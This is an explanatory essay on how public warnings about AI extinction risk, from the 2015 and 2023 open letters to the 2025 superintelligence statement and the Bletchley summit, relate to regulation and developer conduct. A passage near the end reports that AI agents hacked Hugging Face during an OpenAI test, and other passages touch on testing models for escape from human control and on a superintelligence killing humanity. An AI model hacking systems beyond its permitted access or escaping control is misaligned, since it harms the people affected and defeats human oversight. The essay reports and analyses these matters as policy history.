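# How warnings about AI risk are used to win regulation and press developers on safety

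## What warnings about AI are meant to achieve

Since 2023, researchers, advocacy groups and some heads of AI companies have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even one that kills everyone. They mean to inform people, and most also want action, such as a law, an international summit, a pause in development, or a change in how a company tests its products. Much of the pressure falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The gravest danger in these warnings is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Whether a warning is true is a separate question from whether it leads to action.

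### Alarms and risk assessments

Alarm-raising language is public wording that stresses the severity and urgency of a danger in order to get people or institutions to act. Technical risk assessments, by contrast, help officials compare risks and decide which to address first. According to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the academic literature on existential risk from AI, assessors usually express a risk as the amount of loss multiplied by the probability that it occurs. For example, a machine fault that would kill 1,000 people and has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year, which an official can compare with the figure for another fault.

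Multiplying probability by loss is much less helpful for extinction, because nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the probability. The loss is some eight billion lives, so even a probability of one in a million yields 8,000 expected deaths, and one in a hundred yields 80 million. Bareis and colleagues hold that no one can prove or disprove such futures, only judge them more or less plausible. Alarm-raising language avoids this problem by leaving the probability vague ("could", "may") and emphasizing the loss and how little time remains. Campaigners use it to move people and fail if nobody is moved, unlike risk assessors, who can do their job properly by reporting that a risk is negligible.

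Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, pointed out that a plain statement of how likely and how severe a hazard is has the same ingredients as a message written to frighten, so the line between the two is not sharp. Witte also drew on psychological research in which laypeople judged hazards by whether they seemed controllable, familiar, voluntary or catastrophic, rather than by multiplying likelihood by severity. A risk of one in a million could therefore satisfy a risk manager and still strike the public as too high.

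### From asking for research to asking for rules

Public language about AI risk was once very mild. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. Galef (2015) announced it on the institute's website on 11 January, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter discusses benefits more than dangers. It mentions "potential pitfalls" and recommends only "expanded research" on keeping increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "regulation". This mild wording allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign the same letter. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had both said that AI might end the human race, signed it, as did the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought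 press coverage of the risks was one-sided.

By 2023 the tone and the requests had changed. Amid the excitement over the chatbot ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, collected signatures for a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is extinction framing, which presents AI first of all as something that could kill everyone. That October, the institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice asked for three specific US policies in a letter on licensing AI. In 2025 the institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks.

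The later requests differ from the 2015 one chiefly in the burden they place on companies. Research grants take nothing from a company, but a pause takes six months of its work, and a licensing scheme lets an official refuse it permission. A founder who signed happily in 2015 therefore had good reason to hesitate over a pause.

### Two routes from words to conduct

Campaigners expect warnings to change what developers do in one of two ways. The first is through law. A warning raises public concern or reaches legislators directly, and legislators then take up the subject and pass rules that bind every developer in their territory. Any of these steps can fail. Worried citizens may care more about rent, an interested legislator may have no bill to support, and a governor may veto a bill that passes.

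There is some evidence on the early steps, such as getting legislators to engage. In a field experiment for *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some offices received a story, some expert information, and a control group only background on the organisation. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control group, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. An ethical framing did as well as an economic one, and this held regardless of party, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

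A legislator's response to an email doesn't show how they would vote. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media led attention among members of Congress only when the public was discussing AI's economic side. Apparently, legislators will look at a message about ethical harm when an organisation sends them one, but don't follow public discussion of it. Neither result bears directly on framing AI as an extinction risk.

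The other route is to press developers directly, which does not require a majority. A frontier developer depends on customers, investors and a small pool of researchers who can find work elsewhere, so a reputation for recklessness can lose it money and staff. Its employees can object, leave or speak to journalists. Governments can press it in private or ask for public promises, with an implied threat of legislation. This pressure can bring change quickly, but a company can also withdraw a promise quickly, and one firm's promise does not bind its rivals. A firm that expects a law also has more reason to offer a promise, and may do so to make the law look unnecessary.

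### How a danger reaches the agenda

Agenda setting is the process by which an issue becomes one that officials actively work on. The best-known account is John Kingdon's from 1984, which Signé takes as a starting point. Kingdon distinguished three largely independent streams: problems that people have recognised, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly and a well-prepared advocate can push an issue through it. A warning contributes to the problem stream, but it supplies neither a workable bill nor the votes to pass one, so an advocate who has only a warning may have no policy to propose when a window opens.

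Later scholars distinguished getting an issue onto the agenda from getting a policy adopted. In a model by Herweg and colleagues that Signé describes, advocates first join a problem to a proposal. Whether the proposal becomes law is then settled in a separate round of bargaining, where vetoes and party numbers matter. A summit or hearing is therefore evidence that AI has reached the agenda, but not yet that a rule will follow.

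Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, which is different from their opinion on it. A voter may tell a pollster that the government should control AI strictly, then choose a candidate based on housing prices. So a large majority can support regulation in a poll while politicians face very little pressure to act.

A disaster can become a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that draws public and official attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition by Thomas Birkland, under which the event must also be relatively rare, do or threaten harm to a definable place or community, and become known to officials and the public at virtually the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill meets this definition, and it broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings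 in the United States also draw wide attention but do not often change policy, because in a bitter dispute advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem and its solution. According to DeLeo and colleagues, single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and experience of the problem has to accumulate first.

Human extinction fits this theory badly because it would come too late to focus anyone's attention. Campaigners have to rely on substitutes, such as a striking test result, a resignation, a smaller accident or a letter signed by famous people. It is an open question how well a prediction can substitute for an actual disaster such as an oil spill. Research on epidemics offers campaigners some hope. Slow dangers usually gain attention through indicators, the statistics that record a worsening problem, and DeLeo and colleagues observe that when indicators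 mount fast enough, they can affect a government much as a sudden disaster does.

### Fear and the belief in a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. The standard model of how fear appeals work is Witte's extended parallel process model, in which the recipient makes up to two appraisals. The first is of how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. Someone who finds the threat trivial or remote does not make the second. US householders reacted this way in the 1980s when officials urged them to test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer.

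If the threat seems real, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether a proposed remedy would work and whether they can help bring it about. They try to control the danger as long as their sense of efficacy outweighs the threat they perceive. Once the threat seems greater, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting the messenger as a manipulator. So if people have moderate faith in the remedy, raising their fear makes a warning more effective up to that point and counterproductive beyond it.

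Here is an invented message in two versions. Half of a campaign group's mailing list receives this:

> Within a few years, companies may build AI systems that nobody can control. If they do, everyone you love could die.

The other half receives the same two sentences and then three more:

> A bill in the state senate would make outside experts test these systems before release, as they already test aircraft. Your senator votes on Thursday. A call to the office takes two minutes.

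Under Witte's model, both halves feel the threat, but the second is more likely to act on it. The first can only put up with its fear or explain it away.

Experiments support part of this. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest 0.29 standard deviations on average, and by more when the message included a statement about efficacy. Messages without one were weaker but did not backfire, although a strict reading of the model implies that they would. A much smaller analysis, *Threatening communication*, covered only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour. In those, the effect of the threat did depend on efficacy.

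Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found that telling people the remedy works strengthened a fear appeal. Assuring people that they could carry out the remedy added no measurable effect, though only one of the 84 manuscripts in their analysis had varied that assurance by itself.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined were about health, where people can typically carry out the remedy alone, such as by getting vaccinated. Regulating a frontier developer depends on other people. In the invented message, it takes a senator, a majority and a company's compliance, and the reader has to believe in all three. On the other hand, a telephone call is a single act, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found fear appeals more effective for single acts than for behaviour that people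 must repeat.

### Naming a threat to survival

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in the 1990s, holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with standing presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued and an audience accepts the claim. The audience's acceptance permits measures that ordinary politics would not, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal procedure. The theory concerns only whether the audience is persuaded, so it applies to real and imaginary threats alike.

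Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied securitization theory to 25 texts and statements, most of them from US institutions. They distinguished threat language, which justifies exceptional defence, from risk language, which justifies precautions and safety margins. They distinguished both from normal politics, in which people weigh safety against other goods. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of the codes they assigned and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and "militarization" 10.67 per cent, and the report referred to China 696 times. They classed the 2023 extinction statement as threat language on behalf of all humanity. This seems a little strong, since the statement is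 a single sentence that names no exceptional measure.

The effect of a warning depends a good deal on whose survival is thought to be at stake. The political scientist Sears, whom Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells follow, found that great powers tend to compete rather than cooperate when they treat a global danger as a matter of national security. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Alarm about powerful AI can evidently lead to calls to build it faster. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on these grounds, since his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" presents AI as a contest between the free world and China. In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) complains that scholars of existential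 risk mostly leave "security" unexamined or assume it is self-evidently good.

Many of the rules campaigners want do not require any of this. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such duties are routine in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

### Four objections

Some critics object that alarmist language distorts the public's picture of AI, and Bareis and colleagues found many bold and unsubstantiated claims even in the 81 peer-reviewed papers they examined. Others object that it draws attention, money and legislative time away from present harms such as discrimination, deepfakes and job loss. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects this charge, arguing that a broader range of risks strengthens the case for regulating now. Some also suspect developers of self-interest,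 because talk of AI's immense power advertises their products and may help them achieve regulatory capture, in which rules benefit the firms they are meant to restrain. Alarm may also provoke a backlash. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already raised the worry that the subject would become politicised and that honest discussion of it would suffer.

### Questions to put to every campaign

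A warning can precede a law without causing it. Assessing a campaign therefore means asking what the campaigners requested, who heard them, what changed, and what else could explain the change. The last question is the hardest. An accident, an election, a different campaign about present harms, a company's existing plans, or lobbying may account for the same result. Signé reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that the largest technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs", able to influence problems, policies and politics at once. These companies may have shaped the final form of a rule that campaigners asked for.

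The 2015 letter is an easy test of whether a warning achieved its aim. Its signatories asked for research, and their request reached both researchers and a donor. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that on 15 January Musk announced $10 million for research grants along the lines of the letter, to be administered by the Future of Life Institute. The announcement came within days of the letter and matched its request. But Musk had signed the letter, sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, and had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, so he might well have given the money without the letter.

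## Two open letters asking developers to stop, 2023 and 2025

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. No major laboratory paused. In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The companies did not stop after this letter either.

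### The wording of the two demands

| | March 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that replace us, "loss of control of our civilization" | Economic obsolescence, lost freedom and control, national security, "even potential human extinction" |
| Addressee | "All AI labs", then governments if the labs do not act quickly | Nobody by name |
| What must stop | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Developing superintelligence |
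| Timing | Immediately, for at least six months | No date |
| Condition for resuming | None stated, apart from the six months | "Broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in" |

The 2023 letter does not use the word "extinction". It presents the dangers as four rhetorical questions, starting with propaganda and jobs, so someone who worried only about fake news could sign in good conscience. The 2025 letter mentions extinction last in a list of dangers, in a paragraph of context above the demand.

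The two texts differ more in what happens by default. Under the 2023 letter, training could restart after six months unless somebody extended the pause. The laboratories were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, but the letter doesn't cover what should happen if they failed to finish. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition stays until both conditions hold, and nobody has the job of deciding whether the consensus is broad or public support is strong. Only a state can impose a prohibition, so the statement also made no request that companies could accept or refuse.

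The 2023 demand was easier to check than the 2025 one. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested measuring a system's power by the total computation used to train it, though OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4. The 2025 statement concerns systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so a developer can train its next model and claim that it falls far short of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that if the sceptics were right about how distant superintelligence was, a reasonable version of the rule would barely affect development for several years.

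Signatories of the 2025 letter disagreed about whether it called for a ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed the 2023 letter, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the letter as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

### Who signed, and how many

When news of the 2023 letter broke, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. The institute had counted 27,565 by 5 May, and *FLI Open Letters* gives a later total of 31,810. Some early signatures were false, because the letter leaked onto social media early and people maliciously added other people's names. The genuine signatories included Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and several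 research scientists at DeepMind also signed.

The people best placed to pause AI development did not sign the 2023 letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months after the letter came out, he signed the one-sentence extinction statement (Fortune, 2023).

The 2025 statement began with more than 700 names, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). It had over 15,000 by that evening and almost 65,000 by the institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Later totals conflict. The statement's own site shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of letters shows 134,015. Such online counts depend heavily on how widely the organisers promote them.

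The kinds of people who signed changed more than the number of signatures. Most of the prominent signatories in 2023 were academics and technologists. Those in 2025 also included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; evangelical leaders; and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, signed the 2025 letter too.

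The institute released a poll alongside the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone who declines to endorse unregulated development may want light rules or have no opinion.

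### Why experts signed in 2023

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the first signatories why they had signed the letter for *Why They're Worried*. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, some through short online forms, and spoke to 21 signatories.

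Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact.

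They agreed that development was moving too fast. Some hoped to give developers an excuse for caution in a market where slowing down alone would be costly. Others wanted to reach officials, including the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, who said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Many simply wanted the public to pay attention. A few worried mainly about extinction, including the programmer James Koppel, who would stop development if the chance of extinction were even one per cent. Most cared more about misinformation, job losses or the concentration of power in a few companies.

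This was an unreviewed paper for a university course, and a quarter of the people contacted replied, so those with reservations may have been keener to talk. Most of the conversations also took place a month or more after the letter came out, when it was obvious that no pause was coming and easy to say they had never expected one. Still, several respondents admitted to things that reflected badly on them, such as signing a text they hadn't finished reading, which makes their accounts more believable. The institute had drafted the letter with a few experts and heads of non-profits, and the other signatories saw it only when they were invited to sign. The thirty thousand signatures therefore showed wide unease about the pace of AI but much weaker support for the proposed pause.

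### What followed the 2023 letter

Tegmark later told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up". Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

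Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting an early draft of the letter, which had claimed that OpenAI was already training the model, and he presented this as the company's existing plan. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, believed companies had slowed a little but conceded that it was impossible to know.

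Officials did much more than developers, though it is hard to establish how much of this was because of the letter. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute listed a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said in the same document that "no new laws have passed". By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre could add President Biden's executive order, a declaration signed by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's approval of the AI law.

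All of these have other plausible causes. The European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, and the institute had worked on that law before the letter. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anybody could try, were alarming officials directly. In May the heads of the leading companies signed a separate warning, which may have influenced governments more than a letter those companies had ignored.

The institute's best evidence of direct influence comes from the letter's first days. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, cited the letter when it urged governments to move faster on AI ethics, but it was promoting principles it already had. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy filed a complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the complaint is better seen as part of the same push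 than as an independent response.

### The book behind the second campaign

In September 2025, five weeks before the superintelligence statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can specify what goals a system will end up with. In their view, a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would have no reason to keep us alive, and we would not get a second attempt. They propose an international treaty to monitor large collections of AI chips, with military force as a last resort.

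This is the strongest form of the extinction framing. Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that the pause letter didn't go far enough and that the halt should be indefinite. Soares signed both the letter and the 2025 statement, though Mowshowitz reports that he would have worded the statement differently. The book and the statement also shared supporters. Stephen Fry signed the statement and endorsed the book, which Tegmark called the most important of the decade.

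The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and divided reviewers. *New Scientist*'s reviewer rejected its argument as fatally flawed. Its effect on public opinion is unclear, because sales do not show whether readers changed their minds, and the statement followed so soon that either one, or new AI products, could have caused any later rise in concern. At the time, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported a poll in which 30 per cent of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Without an earlier answer to the same question, that figure cannot show a change. The book's title did give campaigners a slogan, which Mowshowitz used in the first lines of his post on the statement to explain why he had signed.

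### Whether a ban is feasible

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He thought people were endorsing a pleasant sentence that they would dislike in practice, because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first show that they share a goal and then work out the plan. Tegmark said campaigners had likewise demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

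Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the exit clause because he could not see how researchers would show a system to be safe if the law kept them from working on it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

Ball and Tegmark then debated the matter on a podcast, and Shapira published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued, roughly, that a ban would need a statute defining what it prohibits, and that any definition is likely to catch systems we would want, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics and writes better code than any human but threatens nobody. He also argued that someone must build at least large parts of a more powerful system to find out whether it is safe, so the law would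 have to license a chosen group to do so, giving that group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence. A regulator would list the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or losing control of the system, and the company would have to show independent experts that the risk was low enough. He said builders of nuclear reactors already have to calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before starting construction. He also cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. US regulators had refused to approve it and the country had few cases, which supports his point better than his mistaken claim that it harmed more than 100,000 American babies.

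Ball replied that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban. Aviation regulators check turbines, alloys and company procedures against detailed standards rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash, and nobody has such standards for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected every profession that felt threatened to turn to a regulator with such a broad remit, until companies had to prove that a model would eliminate no jobs. He preferred to rely on liability, under which victims sue for damages, though he granted that this fails when the damage exceeds a company's assets. Tegmark objected that nobody could collect damages if everyone were dead.

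Tegmark's answer removes the problem of definition but moves the difficulty to the safety case. Reactor engineers can work from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable record for loss of control. A regulator who demanded a number might get one that meant very little, and refusing to accept such numbers would in effect impose a ban.

Neither man could settle whether rival states would cooperate. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, thinks they might. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no government gains from a technology that would strip it of its sovereignty, and proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition. Even a domestic ban would affect a frontier developer, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Assembling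 the coalition looks harder. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

### What a refused demand gains and costs

Tegmark told The Decoder, in *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, that he considers the 2023 letter a success because it made concern about AI mainstream. On this view, many researchers were privately worried and assumed that few others were, until a public list of signatories showed them and officials that the worry was shared. A large demand can also make smaller ones look moderate, so that a legislator who proposes mandatory testing no longer holds the most extreme position in the debate.

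Later events give this some support. In March 2026 *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeated the 2025 demand almost word for word, and this time organisations endorsed it, among them the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). At the UN in September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and the Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing".

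But that summer, during an OpenAI test, AI agents also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI pointed to the hack when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The hack is a more obvious cause of the September speeches than a statement from the previous October. The campaign may have made leaders readier to see the hack as a sign of something larger, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. Data on web searches could show whether interest rose after each letter, but not why. The institute's requests have meanwhile become more specific. Aguirre responded to the UN meetings by asking for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

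Some of the people who argue that the pause letter did harm share its worries. Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was glad at first that it existed, and now thinks he was wrong to be. He says opponents have used it for years as "a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who raises the danger, by assuming that person wanted the pause in 2023 or wants one now. The letter also annoyed AI ethics researchers, who were possible allies but objected that it drew attention away from present harms. The six months then passed with no pause and no disaster, so sceptics could call the letter a false alarm, even though its drafters had never predicted a disaster by then.

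Mowshowitz offers a participant's judgement without any measurement, and opponents who wanted something to use against safety advocates might well have found something else. He is at least admitting his own mistake, even though this does some harm to a cause he supports. He also thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement, which he considers the better text and which did not ask for a pause.

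## The extinction statement and the British AI Safety Summit, 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Britain announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety, and in November it opened a state institute to test AI models. The statement has a stronger claim than any other warning of 2023 to have influenced a government, but Britain had begun to act before it came out, so the claim is weaker than the timing suggests.

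### Why one sentence

The idea came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought a single sentence would win broader agreement than a letter. Each added claim gives someone another reason not to sign, as Altman's complaint about the pause letter had shown. The sentence set no deadline, proposed no policy and did not explain how AI might kill anyone, so people who disagreed about the danger could sign it, as they could the mild letter of 2015. The center also hoped a public list of names would make it easier for experts to raise the worst risks.

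Much of the statement's persuasive force comes from its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already spend money and negotiate treaties on both dangers rather than leaving them to companies or consumers, which implies that AI is the state's business too. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A fear appeal needs to show that people can do something about the threat. The nuclear example does this a little, though the statement itself proposes no remedy.

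The comparison also gives the risk from AI some of the credibility of dangers that have already killed people. The press release's headline went further than the statement and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war". The signatories had agreed only that the risk deserved priority alongside nuclear war, which someone could accept while thinking an AI catastrophe far less likely.

More than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed the statement by the next day, according to *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, several professors from Chinese universities and the heads of three leading developers: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the embarrassing false names that had appeared on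 the pause letter. The sentence required nothing in particular of the three chief executives, so they gave up nothing by signing. This made the list of names more impressive but the request weaker. The sentence was also short enough to reuse easily, and the campaign group ControlAI later built it into a statement for British lawmakers to sign.

### What Britain did, and when

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
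| 29 March | White paper promises a "pro-innovation" approach to AI |
| Mid-April | Ian Hogarth's article on "God-like AI" |
| 24 April | Government announces a taskforce with £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
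| 26 October | Sunak's speech on extinction and loss of control |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park; AI Safety Institute opens |

The March white paper left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. It appeared two weeks after GPT-4 and one week after the pause letter, though officials must have drafted most of it before either came out.

Hogarth, an investor in many AI start-ups, argued in the Financial Times that companies were racing towards a "God-like" AI that they did not know how to control. He wanted governments to slow the race and to confine the riskiest research to a highly secure site. The taskforce the government announced later that month had the more industrial purpose of giving Britain its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and spreading their use.

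So the statement cannot have produced the taskforce or its budget. Ministers had also heard about existential risk before the statement came out. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the subjects discussed on 24 May, six days earlier. New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed such a threat.

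TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the May meeting, that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But that declaration was not yet public. Sunak may have heard about it while the center was still collecting names, in which case it influenced him before it was published. Or the two people may have confused separate conversations. The official record shows only that existential threats came up.

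After 30 May the connection is easier to see. Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". In a speech in London on 12 June he said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about risks, including the most extreme, and gave this as the reason Britain should lead on safety. The taskforce also changed, which suggests that this reason was more than rhetoric. The government appointed Hogarth to lead it two months after his article, and in the announcement he described a plan to "supercharge the field of AI safety". A ministry that still wanted mainly an industrial programme would be unlikely to have chosen him. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on the law blog Inforrm that claims of an existential threat had apparently jolted Sunak into action.

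### What Bletchley produced

Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). He largely got the wording he wanted. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

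In his speech of 26 October, Sunak himself raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence and go extinct. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought "Dr Doom" was a fitting nickname for him. But Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, also called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, described the worst case as unlikely, and said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through its parliament, thought it made no sense to announce a substantial risk and then do nothing about it.

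On the second day of the summit, Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which the government called the first of its kind in the world. The leading companies also said that governments could examine their models before release, though Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that there were few details.

Sunak had obtained a promise of "early or priority access" to AI companies' models at the May meeting, but nobody in Downing Street knew what the phrase covered. According to TIME, officials first asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials then found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They still worried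 that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask testers for their names. The testers agreed not to type in classified material. For example, they asked a model about a harmless virus to learn whether it could help with a dangerous one.

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch. It checked whether they could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and whether they could escape human control. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that such tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out. The institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell how much safer any model had become.

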